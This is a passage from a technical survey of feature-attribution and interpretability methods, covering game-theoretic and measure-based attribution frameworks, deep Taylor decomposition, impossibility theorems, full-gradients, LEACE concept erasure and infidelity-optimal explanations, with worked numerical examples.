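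In this framework, the user chooses the behaviour to explain, the decomposition, and a set of constants that combine the parts. Gevaert and Saeys show that every method that is removal-based in their sense is a value or interaction index for some cooperative game, apart from a possible constant shift. They find this surprising because it includes methods designed without game theory in mind. The result also weakens a common argument for SHAP. If occlusion and permutation importance have a game-theoretic form too, having one does not show that a method is good. SHAP differs in satisfying additional axioms, which need separate justification.

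Gevaert and Saeys try to do more than redescribe existing methods. They regard the usual axioms as poor guides to how a method behaves, because those axioms concern the game and not the model. They instead state "functional axioms", which are guarantees about the model itself, and identify conditions on the decomposition and the constants that are sufficient for each guarantee. Users must still decide which guarantee they need, but they can then work out which decomposition and constants provide it instead of testing methods one by one.

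### Building attributions from indicator functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider the usual axioms too restrictive and start somewhere else. Their objection rests on a theorem about methods that satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom. For a smooth model, any such method gives

φ(x, f) = ∇f(x₀) ⊙ (x − x′) + φ(x, R),

where x′ is the baseline, x₀ is any chosen point, ⊙ multiplies the two vectors feature by feature, and R is what remains of the model after subtracting its linear approximation at x₀. Such a method is therefore a form of gradient times input plus a remainder. If every input lies between 0 and 1 in each feature, the remainder is at most L·d·M/2 in length. Here d is the number of features, M measures the model's greatest curvature, and L limits how strongly the attributions react to a change in the model.

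If the remainder is small, known faults of gradient times input, such as its resemblance to an edge detector, may carry over to every method that obeys the axioms. But the bound is loose. In the running example, d and M are both 2, and L is 2 for the Shapley value, so the bound is 4. The Shapley value and gradient times input actually differ by 1 for each feature. Since the attributions total 6, a bound of 4 still lets the methods disagree widely. The theorem constrains methods more when the model is nearly linear, but the axioms already leave little choice there. For other models, infinitely many methods satisfy the same axioms, as the work on integrated gradients showed, so it is odd to call the axioms "too restrictive".

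Taimeskhanov and Garreau also argue that the axioms are hard to adjust without contradiction. Completeness, for example, cannot hold for every baseline at once, since the same attributions would have to add up to different totals. They keep only linearity and a continuity condition, which says that if two models have nearly the same outputs everywhere, their attributions should be close.

The construction begins with the indicator function of a rectangle, which is 1 inside the rectangle and 0 outside. The rectangle contains the points with x₁ between a and b and x₂ between c and d. Feature 1 gets a score of d − c if the input's x₁ lies between a and b, and 0 otherwise. The score is scaled by d − c because a rectangle that is tall in x₂ hardly restricts x₂, so whether a point is inside depends mostly on x₁. Similarly, feature 2 gets b − a if the input's x₂ lies between c and d, and 0 otherwise.

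Any continuous model is close to a weighted sum of such indicator functions on a fine grid. By linearity, the model's attribution is close to the same weighted sum of their scores. As the grid becomes finer, the attribution for feature 1 approaches

φ₁(x) = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy,

the average output when x₁ keeps its value and the other feature varies. Statisticians have long used this average in partial dependence plots.

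For the running example at (1, 1), the scores are 4.5 for x₁ and 3.5 for x₂, which add up to 8. More troublingly, for the model 3x₁, x₂ gets a score of 1.5 because that is the model's average output, even though the model never uses x₂. Subtracting the average output from every score fixes this and gives 2 and 1 for the running example, the two single-feature parts of the decomposition by averaging. The framework allows both the corrected and uncorrected scores.

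It allows a great deal more, because the scores for the rectangles were only one option. In the general theorem, the user assigns a measure μ to each feature and each input. A measure is a rule that gives every region of the input space a weight, which may be negative. The attribution is then the integral of the model's output with respect to that measure:

φⱼ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμⱼ,ₓ(y).

Conversely, by the Riesz–Markov theorem, every linear method with the continuity property has this form. In the running example, the Shapley value for x₁ weights the function's values at (1, 0) and (1, 1) by ½ and its values at (0, 0) and (0, 1) by −½, which gives 1.5 + 3 − 0 − 0.5 = 4.

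Taimeskhanov and Garreau acknowledge that attribution in their framework amounts to choosing a family of measures, and the range of possible choices is very large. Choosing the measures replaces separate choices of the baseline, the value function and the rule for sharing interactions. The framework therefore meets the demand that free choices be acknowledged, but its premises determine only the integral form, and the number a user gets depends on the measure.

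The continuity condition excludes some methods, including integrated gradients. Adding the ripple 0.01 · sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to a model changes no output by more than 0.01. But it changes the integrated gradients attributions at (1, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), by 100 for x₁ and −100 for x₂, because the ripple is extremely steep across the diagonal. This is a good reason to avoid gradients for someone who wants explanations to depend on what a model outputs, though someone who cares about the model's sensitivity to small changes would want the steepness reported.

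Taimeskhanov and Garreau also tried to choose the measure using an evaluation score. They used recall, the proportion of truly important features that the method marks as important, for linear models whose weights w are known. For each important feature, a measure is optimal if its centre of mass m satisfies |w · m| ≥ α, where α is the threshold for calling an attribution important. Many measures meet this condition. The same measure can even be used for all features, because recall does not penalise a method for marking unimportant features. The approach also requires models whose important features are already known, and such models don't need to be explained.

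### Deep Taylor decomposition

Deep Taylor decomposition was an attempt to give a theoretical basis to one existing method, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), whereas each of the frameworks above covers many methods. Bach and co-workers introduced LRP in 2015. It passes the network's output backwards as relevance, and each unit divides the relevance it receives among the units that feed into it. The shares depend on zᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼxᵢ, the contribution of unit i to the sum inside unit j. One variant, LRP-αβ, treats positive and negative contributions separately, with weights α and β that the user sets in advance.

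In 2017 Montavon and co-workers proposed deriving such rules from Taylor's theorem. For an active unit with output max(0, Σ wᵢxᵢ + b), their method picks a root point x̃, a nearby input at which the output just reaches zero. The unit is linear between the root point and the actual input, so its output is exactly Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ), and each term is the relevance of one input. Repeating this for every unit, layer by layer, carries the relevance back to the pixels.

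Everything depends on the root point. For the unit max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), the output is 1, and the unit reaches zero anywhere on the line 2x₁ = x₂:

| Way of choosing the root point | Root point | Relevance of x₁ | Relevance of x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move towards the origin | (0, 0) | 2 | −1 |
| Change only inputs with positive contributions | (0.5, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Take the nearest root | (0.6, 1.2) | 0.8 | 0.2 |

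In the last row, x₂ gets positive relevance although it lowers the output. The root point (1 − r₁/2, 1 + r₂) gives relevances r₁ and r₂ for any two numbers that add up to 1, because Taylor's theorem fixes only their total.

The middle row is the rule that Deng and colleagues list as deep Taylor, and it equals LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0. The theory can therefore reproduce the existing method if one picks the root point that leads to it. Deng and colleagues also found that when negative contributions interact, the rule gives credit for the interaction to inputs that take no part in it. Sixt and colleagues had included deep Taylor among the seven methods that ignore a network's later layers.

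That last finding led Sixt and Landgraf (2022) to examine the theory in *A Rigorous Study of the Deep Taylor Decomposition*. In a network with several layers, the relevance of a hidden unit is a function of the layer below, and the next expansion requires the slope of that function. If the root points stay fixed when the input changes slightly, the slopes are ordinary gradients and the procedure reduces to gradient times input, so the theory adds nothing. If the root points move with the input, the slopes also depend on how they move. The user controls that movement, and Sixt and Landgraf showed that a suitable choice can justify any explanation. They therefore called the theory under-constrained.

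Sixt and Landgraf also tested the assumption that the unit, or the part of the network under study, is linear between the root point and the input. In trained networks, the root points that the rules imply did not lie in the same linear region as the input, so the expansion did not apply there. People had cited deep Taylor decomposition as a reason to trust relevance maps, and Sixt and Landgraf urged caution about such claims. The maps might still be useful, but deep Taylor decomposition can justify any possible map, so it gives no reason to trust a particular one.

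## What axiom-based attributions provably cannot tell

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value have firmer foundations than deep Taylor decomposition. Once users accept the axioms and fix the baseline, each method gives a single set of numbers. But those numbers may still not be enough to answer people's questions about a model.

The one-feature models f(x) = x and g(x) = 4x − 3x² both output 0 at a baseline of 0 and 1 at an input of 1, so by completeness x gets an attribution of 1 in both. But raising x from 1 to 1.1 raises f to 1.1 and lowers g to 0.77. If x is an applicant's savings and the output is a credit score, saving a little more raises the score under f and lowers it under g. An applicant who knows only the attribution and the score can't tell whether saving more would help or hurt.

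### The theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved that every complete and linear method has this problem once the class of possible models is moderately rich. They treat a question about a model as a choice between two hypotheses. In the example, H₀ could be that a small increase in x lowers the output, and H₁ that it raises it. A test h sees only the attributions φ(f, x) and returns the probability with which it chooses H₁. Two numbers measure how good the test is:

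sensitivity = the lowest value of h(φ(f, x)) over all models f in H₁,

specificity = the lowest value of 1 − h(φ(f, x)) over all models f in H₀.

Each is the probability of a correct answer for the model on which the test does worst. Someone who ignores the attributions and chooses H₁ with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p, which add up to 1. The theorem is that for any test based on the attributions,

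sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

In this precise sense, the attributions are no better than random guessing. In the example, suppose a test returns "raises" 90 per cent of the time when the attribution is 1. It is then right about f 90 per cent of the time and about g 10 per cent of the time.

The result covers questions about how a model behaves near the input. It also applies to algorithmic recourse (finding what a person could change to get a better decision) and to the search for spurious features, which a model should not rely on, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray.

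The proof needs two models that have the same attributions but behave differently near the input. With one feature, x, we can draw any curve between x = 0.9 and x = 1.1 that equals 1 at x = 1. A straight line then joins the curve's left end to an output of 0 at x = 0. By completeness, x gets an attribution of 1 whatever the curve looks like.

With several features, we add up one such function for each. Linearity lets us treat these functions separately, and each feature's attribution is the whole change in its own function. We can therefore choose the attributions and the behaviour near the input independently. For any list of attributions, a model in H₀ and a model in H₁ both have exactly that list. The test returns the same probability c for both, so its sensitivity is at most c and its specificity is at most 1 − c.

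The class of models must contain these constructions. Sums of piecewise linear functions of single features are enough, and ReLU networks can compute them. SHAP usually compares the output with an average over many reference inputs, so the construction also has to produce the right average. If some reference inputs lie outside the neighbourhood, we can raise or lower the function there until the average is right.

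For this result, linearity has to include the dummy axiom. Otherwise, a rule could give x₁ the model's slope in x₁ at the input and give x₂ the rest of the required total. This rule satisfies completeness and ordinary linearity, and it reveals the slope exactly. But it violates the dummy axiom because it credits x₂ even in models that never use x₂. Integrated gradients and marginal SHAP satisfy the dummy axiom, so this counterexample doesn't exempt them from the result.

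### When attributions are still informative

The theorem covers only the worst case, so it can hide useful information. Suppose we want to know whether a model uses a feature. An unused feature gets zero attribution, but so does x in the model 4x(1 − x), which outputs 0 at both the baseline and the input. No test based on attributions can reliably separate these two cases, so sensitivity and specificity again add up to at most 1. However, a non-zero attribution proves that the model uses the feature, because the dummy axiom requires unused features to get zero.

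A function can depend on a feature even when that feature's SHAP value is zero on many inputs. This matters because data scientists often discard features whose SHAP values are small across a dataset. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (2025) gives a counterexample with two features whose possible values form a ring. Feature 1 has a marginal SHAP value of zero at every point on the ring, although the function depends on it there. Marginal SHAP also runs the model on combinations of values that lie off the ring, and the counterexample uses a linear program to choose the outputs at those points so that feature 1's SHAP values on the ring are zero. The SHAP values off the ring are not zero, so checking there would have revealed the problem.

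The theorem also does not rule out guarantees for restricted classes of models. Suppose we know that the slope of a one-feature model never changes by more than K per unit of x. With the baseline at 0 and the input at 1, an attribution of 1 means that the average slope is 1. The slope at the input is then at least 1 − K/2, so if K is less than 2, a small increase in x raises the output. The slope of g changes by 6 per unit, so the bound is 1 − 6/2 = −2, which is exactly the slope of g at the input.

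The same bound holds for integrated gradients with several features if K limits how fast the slope in the relevant feature changes along the straight line from baseline to input. So anyone who knows that a model curves gently can infer something about its local behaviour from the attributions. But the slopes of ReLU networks change abruptly, so the bound doesn't apply to them without further assumptions.

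How often attributions mislead in practice depends on which models training tends to produce. Any test is wrong half the time if f and g are equally likely, but the attribution is a good guide if training nearly always produces models like f. An average-case result therefore needs an assumption about how likely different models are, and the axioms do not provide one.

### Asking the model directly

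Once the question is precise, running the model may be enough to answer it. At x = 1.01, f outputs 1.01 and g outputs about 0.98, so one extra run distinguishes the two models.

Bilodeau and colleagues analysed a procedure that runs the model repeatedly. For recourse, we might ask whether any input close to the applicant's reaches a target score t, where "close" means that no feature changes by more than δ. These inputs form a box. The procedure draws random points from the box, runs the model on each, and answers "yes" if any reaches t. A "yes" is always correct, but the procedure can miss a small region of inputs that reach t.

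To work out how often it misses, suppose that the highest output in the box exceeds t by ε. Suppose also that the output changes by at most L·r when no feature changes by more than r. Then every point within r = ε/L of the peak in each feature also reaches the target. With d features, these points fill a fraction (r/δ)ᵈ of the box, and the probability that n random points all miss them is

[1 − (r/δ)ᵈ]ⁿ.

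If r is a tenth of δ, the procedure needs about 300 runs for a 95 per cent chance of success with two features, and about 30,000 with four. These figures hold if the peak is well inside the box. If the peak is in a corner, then with two features only a quarter of the square in which a run succeeds lies inside the box, so about 1,200 runs are needed.

In one case, Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that the procedure takes about 20,000 runs, which is fewer than the number of samples Lundberg and Lee used for images of digits. But the number of runs rises exponentially with the number of features, so random search is infeasible for a photograph if every pixel can vary freely.

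The procedure needs a limit on how steep the model is. Even with this limit, which makes direct queries reliable, attributions can be ambiguous. For example, f and g are both less steep than a limit of L = 4 between 0 and 1.1, but their attributions are identical.

### Dropping the axioms does not remove the problem

The plain gradient, a local method that is not complete, distinguishes f from g immediately. But *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) showed that local methods have a similar limitation, so giving up completeness is not enough to avoid the problem.

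They start with a class of functions that the model might belong to. A user who sees the prediction can rule out every function that gives a different one, and an explanation may rule out more. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative only if the functions that remain are less complex as a group. They measure this by Rademacher complexity:

Rₙ = E [ max over g of (1/n) Σ σᵢ g(xᵢ) ],

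where the xᵢ are n random inputs, each σᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and g ranges over the remaining functions. The measure is high if the group contains a function to match almost any random pattern of labels. An explanation that doesn't lower it leaves the model free to do nearly anything on other inputs.

The gradient is informative for linear models because, together with the prediction, it determines the whole function. But it is uninformative for the class of all differentiable functions with outputs between −1 and 1, because we can give any of these functions the required gradient by bending it in a tiny region around the input. This leaves its values at the n random inputs unchanged, so it matches random labels as well as before. The gradient is also uninformative for functions that are linear apart from tiny, steep wiggles.

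A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the features. SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones. Gradients become informative when both slopes and curvature are limited, which agrees with the calculation for K above. Another remedy is to guarantee that the explanation holds throughout a region around the input.

"Informative" has a demanding meaning here. The gradient of g correctly shows that a small enough increase in x lowers the output, which may be all someone wants to know. It can't show how small the increase must be, because the slope could reverse immediately beyond the input. Günther and colleagues conclude that explanations of arbitrary complex models at single points are bound to fail, and doubt that current methods meet the requirements of the European Union's AI Act. Their argument is strong for explanations that people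 use to predict or audit a model's behaviour on other inputs, but less relevant to questions about one input.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) applies similar reasoning to counterfactual explanations, which give an example of an input that would have received a different decision. For continuous functions, such an example is uninformative unless it comes with a guarantee of stability. Guaranteeing that the better decision persists as one chosen feature rises further isn't enough, because this covers only a single line through the input space, and the function can still take almost any values elsewhere.

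### Completeness against local dependence

Sometimes the desirable properties conflict. In *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2019) considered piecewise linear models, which include ReLU networks. Inside each region, such a model has the form w·x + b, where w is a list of slopes and b is a constant. They wanted a saliency map to depend only on w and b inside a region, so that it stays the same as the input moves within that region. They called this property weak dependence. Plain gradients have it, but so does guided backpropagation, which shows that weak dependence alone does not make a method good.

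Integrated gradients does not have it. A continuous version of Srinivas and Fleuret's example is

f = x₁ + 2·ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2·ReLU(x₂ − 1).

When both features are above 1, this equals 3x₁ + x₂. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives:

| Input | Output | Attribution to x₁ | Attribution to x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | 6 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| (2, 2) | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| (4, 4) | 16 | 10 | 6 |

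The output is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three inputs, yet their attribution ranking reverses. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive, but the reversal is correct for someone who wants to know how the output built up from the baseline, because x₂ contributed more than x₁ below 1 and less above it. The Shapley value gives the same numbers because the features do not interact.

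Completeness in its usual form conflicts with weak dependence, because attributions that are fixed within a region cannot add up to a total that changes within it. Srinivas and Fleuret proved that weak dependence also conflicts with a looser form of completeness, which requires only that some formula recover the output from the saliency map and the input. The plain gradient meets this looser requirement for a linear model without a constant term, since the dot product of the gradient w and the input x is the output.

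The proof works by counting parameters. With D features, the network's function in each linear region has D slopes and one constant, but a saliency map has only D numbers. Two different linear functions must therefore share a map, and no formula can recover both functions' outputs from that map throughout the region. If the formula only has to recover the difference from a baseline, the same problem arises whenever the input and the baseline lie in different regions. Networks without constants are an exception.

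The counting argument has a gap. Two numbers can be encoded in one by interleaving their digits, so a map with D numbers could in principle store D + 1. Requiring the map to change continuously with the slopes and the constant closes the gap, because no continuous rule can encode D + 1 numbers in D without losing information. This requirement is reasonable for a map that people are supposed to read.

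Srinivas and Fleuret's solution was to report more numbers. For a ReLU network with internal constants b₁, b₂ and so on, the output is exactly

f(x) = Σᵢ xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ + Σⱼ bⱼ · ∂f/∂bⱼ.

The slopes in x together with the terms for the constants are called full-gradients, and they satisfy both requirements. In the example at (4, 4), the features contribute 12 and 4, and the constants inside the two ReLUs contribute −2 and 2, for a total of 16. The slopes and the constants' contributions stay the same throughout the region.

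A real network has too many constants to read one by one, so Srinivas and Fleuret combined the terms into a single image called FullGrad, which is again a saliency map and so cannot satisfy both requirements. They tested it on an ImageNet photograph classifier by blacking out the pixels that each method ranked lowest. Blacking out the pixels FullGrad ranked lowest changed the output less than doing the same for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and two other methods. But FullGrad ignores the signs of the terms, and it did poorly at choosing which pixels to remove to turn a handwritten 8 into a 3. A version that kept the signs did better. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore advised users to choose how to combine the terms according to the application.

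### Axioms before uses

*The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) describes another conflict, which arises when features are correlated. Suppose that annual income and debt-to-income ratio are closely correlated, and that retraining a lender's model with a different random seed can reverse their order of importance. When the order reverses, an attribution method must either change its ranking, be wrong about one of the models, or leave the two features unranked. The paper reports unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets, and proposes averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties.

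The impossibility follows almost directly from the definitions, and computer verification of the proof doesn't show that its further assumptions about particular types of model hold in practice. Caraker and colleagues also misdescribe the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues as a proof that completeness and linearity cannot coexist, when SHAP satisfies both. Requiring stability under retraining makes sense when studying what the data support, but an applicant rejected by one model needs an explanation of that model, and an average over 25 others could be misleading.

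Recourse can conflict with a different kind of stability, in which small changes in the input produce only small changes in the attribution. Suppose that an applicant succeeds if x² is at least 1 and can change x by at most 1. Anyone with x slightly below 0 can succeed only by lowering it, and anyone slightly above 0 only by raising it. An attribution whose sign shows the right direction must therefore be negative just below 0 and positive just above it. If it is also stable, it must be zero at x = 0, which means no change is recommended there even though either direction would work.

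None of these axioms is unreasonable on its own, but people who choose axioms before deciding how they will use the attributions may exclude the answer they need or require properties that no method can have together.

An attribution may also correctly answer a different question from the one its user asked. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with what the model predicts but help it cancel noise. For example, let x₁ be a medical signal plus sensor noise, and let x₂ be the noise alone. The model x₁ − x₂ recovers the signal exactly. If the baseline is zero, then completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom force x₂ to have an attribution of −x₂, although x₂ alone carries no information about the patient. The paper lists Shapley values, LIME and integrated gradients among the many methods that credit such variables. An engineer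 deciding which sensors the model needs should keep x₂, but a doctor would be wrong to read its attribution as a sign of disease.

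## Methods derived from a stated goal

An engineer and a doctor can need different things from the same attribution. A derivation can start from such a need instead of from axioms about explanations. The researcher states exactly what a method should achieve, then works out which procedure achieves it best. This makes the premises easier to judge, because most users know whether they share a goal, even if they have no opinion on an axiom such as linearity. But a goal stated precisely enough for a proof may differ from what the users had in mind.

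### Erasing a concept

A probe can't show whether a network uses a concept, such as the gender of the person a text describes. To test this, researchers sometimes erase the concept from the activations and see whether the output changes. Developers also erase concepts to make classifiers fairer. An early method, INLP, trained a linear probe, removed the direction the probe relied on, and repeated this until new probes couldn't detect the concept. The process could take dozens of rounds and damage unrelated information.

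*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) begins by defining success. Let X be the activation vector and Z the concept. X "linearly guards" Z if, for every convex loss, no linear predictor of Z, of the form b + WX, has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess. Convex losses include the squared error and cross-entropy used in most training.

The main theorem is that X linearly guards Z exactly when every class has the same mean activation vector. The proof that equal means are sufficient uses the convexity of the loss, which implies that a predictor's average loss on a class is at least the loss of its average prediction for that class. For a linear predictor, the average prediction is the prediction at the class mean. If all the means are equal, that prediction is the same for every class, so the predictor can't beat a constant guess.

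For the other direction, suppose that Z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and that the two classes have means μ₁ and μ₀. At the best constant guess, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is −p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀). If the means differ, a small step in the direction μ₁ − μ₀ lowers the loss, so the constant guess is not the best linear predictor.

Many edits make the means equal, including one that replaces every activation with zero. The second part of the goal is therefore to change the activations as little as possible. Among edits that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, the one with the smallest mean squared change is

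r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ).

Here μ is the mean of X. The matrix W rescales the data so that all directions have equal variance and are uncorrelated, P keeps only the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. For a concept with two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, this simplifies to

r(x) = x − c · [cᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [cᵀΣ⁻¹c],

where c lists the covariance of each activation with Z.

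Belrose and colleagues illustrate the result with two activations. The first, x₁, and the concept Z are each 1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the second activation is x₂ = x₁ + Z. Then c = (0, 1), and the formula gives r(x) = (x₁, x₁):

| Original activations | Z | After LEACE | After setting x₂ to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | −1 | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
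| (−1, 0) | 1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |
| (−1, −2) | −1 | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) |

Both edits erase the concept, but the mean squared change is 1 for LEACE and 2 for the simpler edit. LEACE makes the smaller change because x₁ carries no information about Z but helps predict x₂, so LEACE can use x₁ to restore part of what the edit removes.

There are many ways to measure the size of an edit, depending on how much weight each direction gets. The derivation also shows that the same formula minimises every measure that comes from an inner product, so the user doesn't have to choose among them.

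The smaller edit matters in practice. Belrose and colleagues erased information about parts of speech from every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, this raised the prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, SAL, which also makes the class means equal but ignores correlations between activations, raised the error to 3.24. Anyone who had used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech.

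Even with LEACE, the missing concept may not account for all of the increase in error. The error of the two largest Pythia models rose to 3.57 and 3.20, but a model that predicts from token frequencies alone would score 2.66. An error above that level suggests that the edit also disrupted the network in other ways. In some models, erasing the concept at every layer made the activations grow until the computation failed. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by blending LEACE with SAL's projection where necessary. The blend still guarantees equal means, but it is no longer the smallest edit that does.

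### What linear erasure leaves behind

Suppose now that x₁ and x₂ are independent, each 1 or −1 with equal probability, and that the concept is their product, Z = x₁x₂. The points with Z = 1 are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those with Z = −1 are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so X already linearly guards Z and LEACE leaves X unchanged. But multiplying the two activations still recovers the concept perfectly.

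The guarantee also does not rule out a linear classifier that beats chance. Suppose a single activation takes the values −1, −1 and 2 in class A and 1, 1 and −2 in class B. Both means are zero, yet the rule "positive means B" is right in four of the six cases. The theorem allows this because it covers only convex losses, and the number of mistakes is not a convex loss. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) similarly notes that linear scores can still help to rank members of two groups with equal means.

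Equal mean representations for men and women overall don't imply equal means for male and female nurses. Belrose and colleagues trained a classifier to predict people's professions from a language model's representations of short biographies. Erasing gender from the representations reduced the classifier's accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. It also reduced the typical gap between the sexes in how often the classifier recognised members of a profession, from 0.198 to 0.084, but when they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, the gap was 0.158. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes global guardedness from a condition that must hold within each category of the task.

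*Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (Quirke and Belrose, 2025) extended the equal-means theorem to polynomials. If the classes have the same moments up to order N, no polynomial predictor of degree N can beat a constant guess. First-order moments are the means, and second-order moments are averages of products such as x₁x₂. In the example with Z = x₁x₂, that average is 1 in one class and −1 in the other, so a quadratic predictor can predict Z even though a linear one cannot.

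Neural networks can compute more than low-degree polynomials. Belrose and colleagues conjectured that no practical method can hide a concept from every non-linear predictor without destroying other information, unless the researcher knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the activations could store the concept in encrypted form, and erasing it may be as hard as breaking the encryption.

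*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) offers a guarantee under stronger assumptions. The method trains an encoder to map the activations x to a vector z, and a decoder to rebuild x from z and the concept. If z is statistically independent of the concept, no predictor of any kind can recover the concept from z. If the decoder rebuilds x perfectly, z keeps all the other information in x.

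Both can be true only if the rest of the information is independent of the concept, which Simai and colleagues call an idealised assumption. The assumption fails for biographies because some professions have a higher proportion of women than others, so a representation that keeps the profession also reveals something about gender. Training also may not reach the ideal conditions. With representations from the language model BERT, a classifier could guess gender from z with about 56 per cent accuracy, which is roughly chance in this dataset. Accuracy in predicting profession was about 74 per cent, compared with 56 to 61 per cent for the best previous method. With LLaMA representations, the reported gender accuracy was about 63 per cent.

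*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a representation edited to contain no information about a concept A can retain at most H(X | A) bits of information about the original representation X. H(X | A) is the uncertainty about X that remains once we know A. Suppose there are four equally likely activation vectors, two for women and two for men. Each vector carries two bits of information, one of which is gender, so at most one bit can remain. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) found a similar trade-off in experiments. The fewer dimensions their method preserved, the harder it was to recover the concept.

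LEACE is one of the cleanest derivations in the field. Its goal makes sense without the method, its proof is short, its formula is easy to compute, and it has few hidden choices. Its weakness is that the theorem covers only linear predictors. A researcher who wants to know whether a network relies on gender needs to hide gender from the rest of that network, which is not a linear predictor. Belrose and colleagues justify the linear goal by citing evidence that networks store many features in linear subspaces. How well LEACE works depends on how far this holds for the concept and network in question.

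### Predicting the effect of changes

Infidelity does for attributions what guardedness does for erasure. An earlier section used it to score existing methods, but Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, also asked which explanation has the least of it. The goal is that an explanation φ should predict how the output responds when the input changes. If I is a random change that the user cares about, the infidelity of φ is

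E[(Iᵀφ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

The first term, Iᵀφ, is the drop in output that the explanation predicts when I is subtracted from the input, and f(x) − f(x − I) is the actual drop.

Finding the best φ is an ordinary least-squares problem. Let A be the average of IIᵀ, and let b be the average of I multiplied by the actual drop. Expanding the square gives φᵀAφ − 2bᵀφ plus a constant. The slope of this expression in φ is 2Aφ − 2b, which is zero when

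φ = A⁻¹b,

provided A is invertible. Yeh and colleagues write the same solution in terms of integrated gradients, whose completeness lets them replace the actual drop with Iᵀ times the average gradient between x − I and x. The best explanation is then a weighted average of integrated gradients over many baselines, which resembles SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy images. So averaging of this general kind does follow from a goal, and the goal also determines how much noise to use, because the noise is the set of changes that the user wants to predict.

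The distribution of I determines which method comes out:

| Changes to predict | Explanation with the least infidelity |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | The gradient |
| Removing one feature | Occlusion |
| Removing all features together | Any attribution that satisfies completeness |
| Removing groups of features, with KernelSHAP's weights | The Shapley value |

In all rows except the first, we multiply each φᵢ by the distance between the feature and its baseline to get an attribution.

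For f = 3x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂ at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), removing x₁ lowers the output by 5, removing x₂ lowers it by 3, and removing both lowers it by 6. If we care only about removing one feature at a time, the attributions 5 and 3 have no error. If we care only about removing both, any two attributions that sum to 6 have no error. If we weight all three removals equally, the solution is 13/3 and 7/3, which is off by 2/3 for each removal. As we put more and more weight on removing both, the solution approaches the Shapley values, 4 and 2. KernelSHAP's formula gives removing both infinite weight, so it is a limit of distributions over removals rather than one of those distributions.

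The choice between occlusion and the Shapley value therefore depends on which removals people want to predict and requires no fairness axiom. The remaining infidelity of (2/3)² = 4/9 also shows that two numbers can't describe this model exactly.

The approach also handles the savings example from the previous section, where g(x) = 4x − 3x² and the input is x = 1. For a change of size I, the best explanation is −2 + 3I. Removing the feature means I = 1 and gives an explanation of 1, the same as integrated gradients. For an applicant who wants to know what happens if savings rise by 0.1, I = −0.1 and the explanation is −2.3, which correctly predicts that the score will fall by 0.23.

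The derivation doesn't supply the distribution of changes, as Yeh and colleagues acknowledge. Choosing this distribution is easier than choosing a value function or a family of measures, because it refers to events that the user can describe. They suggest two new distributions. One adds noise to the baseline, and the other removes square patches of an image, since removing scattered pixels loses little information when their neighbours remain. But a patch still has to be replaced with something, so the problem of how to represent a missing feature remains.

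Yeh and colleagues studied a second goal, low sensitivity, which means that small changes in the input should change the explanation very little. The method that best meets this goal gives every input the same explanation, which is uninformative. A method derived from a stated goal can therefore be useless if the goal is poorly chosen. Yeh and colleagues treated low sensitivity as a secondary aim and showed that moderate smoothing of an explanation can lower both its sensitivity and its infidelity.

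### Feature values that guarantee a prediction

Some users want a reason in the form "your income and your debts settled it" instead of a list of numbers. Logic-based explanation starts from that goal. For an input x, a set S of features is sufficient if the model gives the same prediction whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the others take:

f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z.

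Since the set of all features is always sufficient, the goal also requires minimality. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if removing any of its features makes it insufficient, and cardinality-minimal if no sufficient set has fewer features. Marques-Silva and colleagues used subset-minimal sets to judge which features SHAP should have treated as irrelevant.

Suppose a lender's model approves a loan if the applicant has both a high income and low debts, or has a guarantor. For an applicant with all three, {guarantor} and {high income, low debts} are each enough to guarantee approval. Both sets are subset-minimal, because removing any feature from either one would lose the guarantee. Only {guarantor} is cardinality-minimal, because it has the fewest features.

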